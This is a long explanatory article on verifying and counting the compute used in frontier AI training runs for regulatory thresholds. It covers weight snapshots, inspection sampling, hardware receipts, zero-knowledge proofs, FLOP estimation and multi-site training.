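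The developer could log each repair as it happened, with the time and the identifiers of the old and new chips. The verifier would compare the log with the next round of reports to distinguish ordinary maintenance from an unexplained new chip, or a supposedly scrapped one that appeared in another cluster.

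## How could a training run be attested from its model state?

A list of chips goes out of date whenever engineers replace a board, but the same model continues training on the new chips. Its weights depend on the data and settings that produced them, so they are evidence of the run wherever it takes place. Shavit used this idea in the first full design for checking training runs, which combines weight snapshots, training transcripts and inspections of a random sample of chips.

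### Recording the weights

The snapshot procedure has four steps:

1. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware pauses the chip. The timing has to be unpredictable, because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load a harmless set of weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the chip's weight shard to the server's main processor, and the developer stores the copy.
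3. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash away, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the developer for the shard. The developer can't substitute a different shard, because its hash would not match.

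Shavit assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. He keeps snapshots rare because the chips in a training job work in sync, so pausing one can delay the rest. The 10,000 chips in the example run would take about 100,000 snapshots in 100 days, or one every 86 seconds. If each snapshot froze the whole job for a second, the run would take a little over 1% longer.

The verifier also has to know that the chips run the logging firmware. Shavit proposes that manufacturers sign only firmware that takes snapshots and that chips refuse older versions. A verifier who suspects the manufacturer of helping the developer would need an independent way to examine the firmware. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of memory. It could log the regions the developer claims to have used, along with a copy of the program, so that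 an inspector can check the claim later.

A harder problem is that the same chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from training. Until someone finds a simple way to do so, Shavit would exempt some of the chips. Any proof would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

### Why a shard identifies a run

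Llama 3 405B was divided among groups of 128 chips, so each chip held a shard of about 3.2 billion weights. Even if an inspector rounded every weight to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. The settings, the random seed and the order of the data determine which one training produces. Repeating the run with the same inputs produces almost the same shard, but changing the data produces a different one.

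An inspector can learn nothing from a shard alone, because a slice of a model doesn't work without the rest. The shard becomes useful with the transcript, which contains checkpoints of the whole model and the settings, random seed and data that produced them.

If the training in the transcript produces weights that contain the shard, the inspector knows which run the chip was working on. They can then use the transcript to find the total computation, look for forbidden kinds of data, or test the resulting model's abilities. The inspector can therefore examine the history of the entire model from a single shard of about 6 GB and the transcript.

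Attesting a run from a shard works only if the developer can't write a false transcript that leads to the same shard. Shavit calls this assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. The developer might, for example, keep the true shard and invent the rest of the model. The invented layers would need a believable training history and would have to feed the real shard exactly the numbers it received in the original run. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as faking a transcript for the whole model.

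### How many chips to inspect

Since one matching snapshot exposes the whole run, inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Shavit gives a formula for its size, written here in two lines:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × T_m / T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the chance of catching the run that the verifier wants.
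- H is the size of run that the rule covers, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- T is the length of the run in days, and T_m is the length of a monitoring period.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains a snapshot from the run.

The run needs at least H / (a × T) chips to finish in time, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term in brackets is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. If inspectors examine n chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the number of inspections for the whole run, and T_m / T is the share that falls in each period.

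Shavit's table includes a hypothetical language model that needs 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Suppose its developer owns 100,000 H100s, the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection, and a monitoring period lasts 30 days:

1. One chip performs up to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips.
2. Those 314 chips are 0.314% of the developer's stock. About 95% of them will have logged a snapshot in 30 days, so q is 0.298%.
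3. ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) is about 771 inspections a year, or 63 every 30 days.

The table also gives 771. Its caption describes 30-day runs, which would make the figure 758, so Shavit seems to have calculated it for a year-long run. The difference is small because run length has little effect on the number of inspections.

Inspectors would therefore check fewer than 1% of the chips each year. The number of inspections needed grows roughly in proportion to the developer's stock of chips and falls as the run gets larger. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections are enough, but a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, needs 24,300. By the same formula, enforcing the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would take about 7,600 inspections a year for every 100,000 chips.

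Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and a run that ends just above H leaves few later snapshots. To start the guarantee at 10^25 FLOP, a verifier would set H to half that and need about 1,500 inspections a year instead of 771.

Most real runs would be easier to catch than the table suggests, because the formula assumes the developer runs as few chips as possible, all at full speed. If the developer in the running example owned 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for 100 days, a single round of 63 inspections after the run would miss it only about 0.13% of the time.

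Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one run, which would make the run harder to detect by inspecting any one company's chips. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as one pool. He estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million faster chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

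### Using more chips for less time

Shavit's Theorem 1 shows that, for a fixed snapshot rate and a fixed amount of work, a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a forbidden run over more chips for less time. Snapshots are rare, so a developer might try this to finish before most of the chips had logged anything.

This is because the expected number of snapshots depends on chip-days, which stay the same when the work is spread over more chips. The snapshots are then spread over more chips too, so an inspector is more likely to pick a chip that has one. The table applies his formula to the run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the 100,000 chips, with one round of 63 inspections after the run.

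| Days of work per chip | Chips used | Share of those chips with a snapshot | Chips that would expose the run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,819 | 95% | 3,629 | 90% |
| 10 | 11,458 | 63% | 7,243 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 57,292 | 18% | 10,385 | 99.9% |

The proof has an error in a derivative, but the theorem is correct because (1 − e^(−ft)) / t always falls as t rises. Shavit proves the theorem for runs that fit into one monitoring period and says the extension to longer runs follows directly.

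A developer could instead use fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would then be less likely to pick one of those chips in any one round, but they would have more rounds before the run ended. Shavit finds that even making the run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, so the delay hardly seems worthwhile.

The theorem covers chips used one after another as well as chips used together, so it still applies if the developer moves a job halfway through. The formula has no term for a building, a network or a group of servers. If an engineer removes a faulty chip on day 40, its snapshots remain in its memory, and the replacement starts logging its own. An inspector who finds either chip can match its snapshots to the same transcript. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on how the chips are grouped into clusters, although inspectors still need a complete inventory of the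 developer's chips to sample from.

### Checking a transcript

The verifier needs to test whether a transcript is true. Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original, require the developer to hand over secrets, and produce weights that drift from the originals because of small differences in hardware.

Shavit starts from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help a model's owner prove that they had trained it. The owner keeps checkpoints k updates apart. The checker confirms that the initial weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and trains from the first of each pair using the recorded data. The result should be close to the second checkpoint:

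‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

W(i+k) is the recorded checkpoint, W′(i+k) is the checker's own result, and the bars denote the distance between the two lists of weights. The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise and depends on the number of updates. Later researchers showed that a forged transcript could pass these early checks.

A developer under inspection is also a more dangerous opponent than the thief Proof-of-Learning was meant to stop, because the developer knows the true transcript, has the original data and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit therefore defines a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The check must accept a true transcript with high probability and take no more than a set time, J. Turning the true transcript into a substantially different one that passes must take at least another set time, F. A good check has a small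 J and an F so large that cheating isn't worthwhile.

Nobody had found a check that provably met this standard when Shavit wrote, and he expected it to be harder than Proof-of-Learning, which was itself still a matter of rules of thumb. He suggests several things that would help the verifier in the meantime:

- The developer submits the transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some of them secret, as nuclear inspectors do.
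- The developer commits to the settings and data at the start, by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them. The developer can't then tailor the data to a snapshot that doesn't exist yet.
- The developer must generate the initial weights from a short seed by a known method, which also matters when one run appears in the records as several.

To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The verifier first receives only hashes of the transcript and uses them to choose which segments to test. The developer loads the real files into the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. The two sides may need a trusted cluster for each type of chip, since different chips give slightly different results.

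Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed to repeat a segment but increases storage. If the developer of the example run saves one checkpoint a day, each segment is a day's work for 10,000 chips, and a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would need 100 days to repeat it. With a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the same cluster could repeat a segment in about 25 hours, but the developer would have to store 9,600 checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the weights would take up almost 8 petabytes, not counting the optimizer state.

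The developer also has to keep transcripts for small runs, because inspectors who find a shard can't tell whether it came from a large run or a small experiment until they see the matching transcript. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments would have to record them all, or at least those that used chips the inspectors might choose. Shavit leaves open whether a developer could prove more easily that a chip worked only on short runs.

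### Removing hardware noise

The tolerance ε is a weakness because the verifier could accept a deliberate difference as noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to verify training without a tolerance. If a customer pays a company to train a model and suspects that the company didn't train it as agreed, an independent auditor repeats the training and compares the results. The method is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless there is a reason to challenge it.

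Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different GPUs divide up the work differently, and the resulting differences grow over many updates. Srivastava and colleagues train in higher precision than the final model needs and round after each layer, which removes most of the noise. Sometimes the trainer's result still falls just above a rounding boundary and the auditor's just below it, so the two round in opposite directions. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded when a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

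When repeated training produces identical weights, the two sides can compare hashes. Each side builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints. Every hash in the tree covers two from the layer below, up to a single "root" that covers them all. If the roots match, so does every checkpoint. If they don't, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about seven comparisons for 100 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one to see who is right.

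Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and the auditor's rerun took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per update, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights each time. The auditor used only 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions in each update, so predicting the doubtful cases better could make the records much smaller.

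Srivastava and colleagues repeated training exactly on different chips, but at a scale far below frontier training. Llama 3 405B has about 3,500 times as many weights as GPT-2, and they leave training spread over many chips to future work. Their auditor also repeats the full run and sees the data, which Shavit ruled out for large developers. The rounding method might still be useful for repeating short segments inside a trusted cluster, because the verifier could then require an exact match.

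### Receipts from a second processor

Shavit's method reconstructs a run after the fact from scattered snapshots. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead proposes keeping a continuous record. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. When the chip produces an output such as a gradient or an updated shard of weights, the guarantee processor would sign a "receipt" for it that records which data the chip processed and how.

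Each chip sends its receipt with its result to the next chip, whose guarantee processor uses that receipt in making its own. Anyone with the final receipts can trace a trained model through every device that contributed to it, back to the randomly initialised weights. If a chip fails, its replacement receives the shard with its receipt and continues the chain. Like a weight snapshot, a receipt identifies the work regardless of which machine did it.

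The processors could also combine many detailed receipts into one general statement, such as that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. If the receipts contained hashes of the data, a developer could later show an auditor exactly which data went into the model. Using receipts would avoid most of the work of repeating training segments, because the guarantee processor monitors the computation as it happens.

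This approach requires new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways to provide it. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board offers the best security, but the paper estimates that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace ordinary ones in frontier training. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the paper was written, they would not replace ordinary chips until the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2033.

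Engineers could attach a separately made processor to existing chips sooner, for example by replacing the card that connects the chip to the network, but an attacker might find it easier to separate that processor from the AI chip. New firmware or software could be introduced even sooner, but would rely on the security features already in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already developing software to give a credible record of how a model was trained.

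For checking past runs, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that no one could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Promises about future runs need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tries to open it. The design also doesn't yet prevent a developer from doing part of the work elsewhere and feeding in the result as ordinary training data, which would leave the computation behind it out of the receipt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats this problem as probably solvable, but it means that a receipt is only as complete as the receipts for everything that went in.

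### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to show that it followed a declared training procedure while keeping the data, weights and model design secret. The verifier would not need the developer's files or a trusted cluster. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove a single update of a 10-million-weight model on 16 images.

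In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could reduce the cost enough for models the size of Llama 3 405B. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the chips publish Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every update. Devices on the links between servers separately hash the traffic.
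3. The verifier chooses an update to check, and random positions within its results, after the developer has published the roots.
4. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the update and runs a public checking program on the chosen numbers. The program produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes that they match the published roots and that the arithmetic is right.

The saving comes from checking a random sample of the numbers instead of all of them. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks would miss every wrong entry is about 10^−20. Catching a developer who changed a much smaller share would take a larger sample, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that security against such small changes has not yet been proven.

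They put the extra cost to the developer at 2 to 10% of the training budget. The parts of that figure have very different support:

| Part of the cost | Claimed share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
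| Storing the weights of the last 100 updates | Under 0.1% | Estimate, 81 TB |
| Proofs for a sample of updates | About 0.33% | Estimate from the number of operations |

The figure was also measured with a simpler way of dividing up the model than Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Meta split each layer's arithmetic across eight chips in a server, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making this exactly repeatable reduced communication speed by 64 to 89%, depending on the method. They expect to fix this with custom software, which nobody has yet tested in a full run. The overhead of repeatability also rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192.

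The central step is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through the model to find how to change each weight. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet produced such a proof for a full language model using the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failure would force a redesign, so their estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on this step working. The word "possible" in the paper's title refers to an argument about feasibility, and so far there is only a detailed plan with a few measurements.

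Exact checking also has to deal with hardware errors. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3 405B. Treating every wrong number as cheating would lead a verifier to accuse honest developers, but ignoring them all could let a dishonest developer pass off cheating as hardware error.

This scheme depends more on the cluster than Shavit's does because it needs devices on the network links. Without them, a developer could publish consistent hashes for training that never took place. The verifier must know which links the run uses and install equipment on them. If the scheduler moved the job to other servers, those would need the same equipment. The devices also can't see traffic between the GPUs inside a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet extended the design to runs that span several sites, or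 to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance. This works for pre-training, where they can assemble the dataset beforehand, but not for much of reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Those attempts depend on weights that don't exist yet, so the developer can't hash the data at the start. The developer could commit to the data as the model generates it, but by then it might already know what some of the snapshots contain.

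Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds instead. The weights and seed determine the model's attempts, so the verifier can check whether the recorded ones are genuine. They recommend starting with tasks that have simple rules for success, such as writing code that passes its tests. If a second model scores the attempts, the developer would also have to prove how it trained that model. This extension is one of their 13 open problems.

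Receipts would not need an advance commitment, because the guarantee processor records data when they arrive. The model's attempts would have their own receipts, which would pass to the chips that train on those attempts. This works only if the chips generating the attempts also have guarantee processors. Otherwise the attempts would be recorded as ordinary data, with no evidence of which model produced them or how much computation it used.

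## How is a run's FLOP total counted as it moves between chips?

Weight snapshots and receipts can connect a chip to the run it worked on. To apply a legal threshold, the verifier also needs the run's total FLOP, and that total has to stay correct when the work moves to other chips. The verifier can estimate it from either the hardware or the model.

### Two estimates of the example run

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out both methods. The hardware method is the multiplication used earlier for the example run:

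C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed the chips achieve. For the example run, C is 3.46 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model method counts the arithmetic that the training requires, whatever the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Backpropagation often takes about twice as much arithmetic as this forward pass, which adds another 4, according to *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. Some software counts a multiplication and addition as one operation, which would halve the total. The full version of that work, published by Epoch AI, a research institute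 that tracks trends in AI, counts them as two because chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds.

If the example model has 400 billion weights and trains on 14.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.44 × 10^13) = 3.46 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as the hardware method. These numbers are realistic, since Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B implies about 15.6 trillion tokens by the same formula.

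The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, which an outsider can't determine from a list of chips. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed utilisation, and how many tokens the model would have to train on for the other method to give the same estimate.

| Assumed utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Estimated total | Tokens needed to match | Day the run passes 10^25 FLOP |
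|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Average across a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.2 trillion | 58 |
| 30% | Sevilla and colleagues' advice for language models | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10.8 trillion | 39 |
| 40% | Example run | 3.5 × 10^25 | 14.4 trillion | 29 |
| 50% | European Commission's worked examples | 4.3 × 10^25 | 18 trillion | 24 |

A developer who assumed 30% utilisation would report 2.6 × 10^25. The Commission's 30% margin would allow for a total of up to 3.4 × 10^25, just short of the true one. A developer who assumed 50% utilisation would be within the margin. The choice between two published rules of thumb can therefore determine whether an estimate is acceptable.

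The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large AI companies set up, has argued for a tighter standard. Its *Issue Brief* calls the model method more precise and often preferable, and accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. It still considers the hardware method valid, particularly for initially identifying models that might be near a threshold.

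### When the chips change during the run

Under the Commission's annex, a provider that uses different numbers of chips at different times applies the hardware formula to each period and adds the results. Suppose the developer moves the example run on day 60 to 4,000 newer chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which keeps the combined peak the same. At 40% utilisation, the first 60 days contribute 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP and the last 40 contribute 1.38 × 10^25, so the total doesn't change. If utilisation fell to 30% after the move, the total for 100 days would be 3.1 × 10^25, and the developer would need about 13 more days to finish the same training. The model method gives 3.46 × 10^25 for the completed run in either case, because moving the job doesn't change the number of weights or tokens.

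If the two types of chip work side by side, the annex uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. It doesn't explain how to average their utilisation. Suppose 5,000 older chips run at 50% of peak and 2,000 newer ones at 30%. Averaging by the number of chips gives a utilisation of 44%, but the newer chips are faster and idle for longer, so the true figure is 40% and the FLOP estimate would be 11% too high. The developer can avoid this error by calculating the FLOP for each type separately.

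Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and they calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count an operation the same way in every format. The ceiling of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the example cluster therefore applies only to 16-bit work. In 8-bit, the same chips could reach 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed California's threshold.

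Runs often mix number formats. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers, weights each format's peak speed by the time spent in it. If an H100 does half of its FLOP in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, the combined peak is about 1,320 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A simple average would give 1,480 because it ignores that the slower half takes twice as long.

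### What the chip's own counters show

A verifier could measure utilisation instead of guessing it. NVIDIA's GPUs already have counters for the share of clock cycles in which their matrix-multiplication circuits are busy. These circuits do almost all of the arithmetic in training. Pedersen and colleagues calculate utilisation by multiplying that share by the chip's current clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If an H100's circuits are busy for 50% of cycles and its clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. The method needs no changes to the training program.

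They tested it on thousands of single matrix multiplications, where the correct answer is known. The counters read one to two percentage points too high, mainly because the software pads matrices with zeros when they don't divide evenly into blocks, and the chip multiplies the zeros too. For the example run, an error of two points would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the total.

The counters and the training software's own figures agreed less closely on real jobs. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, their averages were nearly equal (25.0% and 25.1%), but they differed by more than ten percentage points in about a fifth of the jobs. For jobs on at least 768 GPUs, they agreed to within five points on average. In a month-long run of 174 jobs on 6,144 newer GPUs, the two measures were almost perfectly correlated once the engineers had averaged the readings for each job.

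The counters record busy cycles, not FLOP, and a chip does twice as many operations per busy cycle in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A signed counter reading would therefore prove how much work was done only if it came with a signed record of the number formats used.

### Where the chip and the model give different totals

The backward pass needs the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. If the forward pass takes F operations and the backward pass 2F, full recomputation raises the total from 3F to 4F. For a video model trained on 256 GPUs, the software reported 26% utilisation and the counters 34%. Pedersen and colleagues found that recomputation explained most of the gap, since including it raised the software's figure to 33%.

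With full recomputation, the chips in the example run would perform 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, although 6 × P × D would still be 3.5 × 10^25. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates a proportionally larger gap with a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula 6 × P × D has to count only the weights that each token uses. A model with 400 billion weights that uses 40 billion for each token needs about a tenth of the FLOP that the formula would give if it counted all the weights. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

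Developers themselves miscount FLOPs. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs reported 54% utilisation, which made it look like one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, but the counters showed 26%. The training software's formula was written for expert layers that work on lists of 2,048 numbers, but this model first compressed the lists to 512. The corrected formula gave 18%, more than a quarter below the counters' figure. That gap is nearly as large as the Commission's error margin.

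In reinforcement learning, generating a token of a model's attempt takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes about 6. In an example from the Commission's annex, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If all the samples are the same length, generation takes 200 units of work and training takes 60, so counting only the training would miss 77% of the total.

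Utilisation is also harder to estimate when much of the work is generation. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an NVIDIA design that runs the memory-heavy phase of generation on one set of GPUs and the calculation-heavy phase on another. This raises utilisation without changing any chip's peak speed, so a percentage measured on an ordinary training cluster would be a poor guide to utilisation during generation. A verifier would need to measure utilisation separately for generation and training.

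### What a signed running total would need

All these estimates depend on the developer honestly reporting the chips, the tokens or the counters. To attest the total instead, the chips would have to sign a count that stays with the job as it moves between them, which requires four things.

A chip's existing performance counters are unsuitable for metering FLOPs because users can control and reset them, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A secure meter would use a counter that can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Flash memory can do this, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent use. The paper suggests saving the count once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save it again if the power fails. Without the capacitor, a developer could cut the power every 59 minutes and keep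 most of the work off the record.

A lifetime total doesn't show which job the chip was working on, so the chip would have to sign one reading when a job starts and another when it stops, each with the job's identifier. In the example run, each chip's count would rise by 3.46 × 10^21 between the two readings. If the developer chose the identifier, they could give two halves of a run different identifiers. A hash of the checkpoint that the chip loaded would be better, since it connects the reading to the model's lineage.

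Chips in a training job constantly send each other results, and each result depends on work by many chips. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it counts those 2,000 twice and records 5,000 FLOP instead of 3,000.

They solve this by making the guarantee processor an "Interlock", which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through:

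1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The Interlock creates a random session identifier for the chip and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the Interlock attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

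In the small example, the log would list 2,000 FLOP for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, and the first chip's work could not be counted twice. The same rule covers replaced chips. If a chip in the example run fails on day 40, its entry stays at about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the spare that takes over reaches about 2.1 × 10^21 by day 100. Together they equal the total for a chip that ran throughout. The log would take up only about 30 MB for a million chips and 0.3 MB for 10,000.

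When data leaves the cluster, the Interlock can sign a certificate that contains the log. The certificate would also need a hash of the checkpoint; otherwise, the developer could attach a small run's certificate to a large run's weights. Each chip saves its own shard with its own log, and nearly all the logs list the same 10,000 chips. Adding the totals from just two shards would give 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the true figure, so the verifier has to merge the logs first, keeping the highest count for each session. When the job resumes from the checkpoint, the old log has to come with it, or the count would restart from zero.

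Petrie and Aarne's method counts the work that *could* have influenced the weights, which may be more or less than the work that did. If a chip runs safety tests between updates, its session count includes them. If a chip generates only failed attempts and never sends anything on, its work is left out. To catch uncounted work fed in as ordinary data, the Interlock logs a hash of all outside data, and an auditor can later confirm that people, not another model, produced it.

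None of this exists as a product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that rates such on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes. Researchers have begun to test cruder estimates that don't rely on the developer's reports. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* measures the energy a small computer uses per trillion FLOP on jobs of known size, then uses energy readings to predict the size of other jobs. This is difficult partly because the device reports only its total energy use, not the GPU's share. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tests FLOP estimation for treaty verification on a server with two older V100 GPUs. Both experiments are thousands of times smaller than a frontier run.

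### Operations performed and operations that shaped the weights

The chips can perform more FLOP than go into the final model, so a rule has to specify which total it limits. If the developer of the example run uses full recomputation and also trains a branch of the model for ten days before abandoning it, the chips perform 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 110 days. Excluding recomputation, the total is 3.8 × 10^25. Excluding the abandoned branch as well, it is 3.5 × 10^25, so the chips performed almost 50% more FLOP than went into the final weights.

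A threshold on model training should count only the operations that shaped the final weights. Lawmakers count FLOP as a rough guide to what a model can do, and recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. If the threshold counted every operation, two developers could train identical models on identical data and fall on different sides of it because one had chips with less memory. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument about recomputation, and would also leave out abandoned branches, since the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission does, however, count rejected samples, because the developer had to generate all 100 to find the best 10, so that work influenced the weights.

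A verifier should start from the operations performed, because those are all a chip can measure. The developer would then have to justify each deduction from that total. For recomputation, the verifier could repeat a short segment of the training transcript and see how much of the work was redundant. Full recomputation accounts for a quarter of the chips' total, so a larger deduction would need another explanation. For an abandoned branch, the developer would have to produce its checkpoints and show that the final model doesn't descend from them. Any work the developer couldn't explain would count towards the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records, and an honest developer can meet it by keeping them.

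Distillation is harder to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that distillation, synthetic data and reward models improve a model using computation that existing measures miss. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to weight updates unless clear criteria exclude it. It also warns that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on training that resembles inference.

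An Interlock log would include the teacher's training if the teacher's outputs came with their own log, whereas the Commission doesn't count that computation. A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of the example model would have a logged total of about 4 × 10^25, eight times the FLOP of its own training. Because the log lists each session separately instead of keeping a single running total, a verifier could subtract the teacher's share only where the law excludes it.

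## What happens when one run uses several sites?

The example run has used only one building so far, but some real runs use several sites, mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing such runs, puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one customer, so a developer may prefer several smaller data centres in different places.

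### Runs that have used several data centres

The clearest examples come from Google. *Gemini* (2023) describes how the company trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, on pods of 4,096 TPU chips in several data centres. The chips in each pod divided the model between them. The pods worked on different data and combined their results over Google's own network at every update, so all copies of the weights stayed identical. Engineers call this synchronous training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says it is unclear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were.

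Two major generations later, Google did the same with pods of 8,960 newer chips, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, Epoch AI, 2025) describes the data centres in that run as nearby buildings. The chips spent 93% of their time on useful training steps, compared with 97% for a smaller run on older chips, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

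OpenAI may have done something similar. In his notes on *GPT 4.5*, Glenn Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the company had to use several. In the quoted remark, Tootoonchian doesn't say whether the clusters were at different sites.

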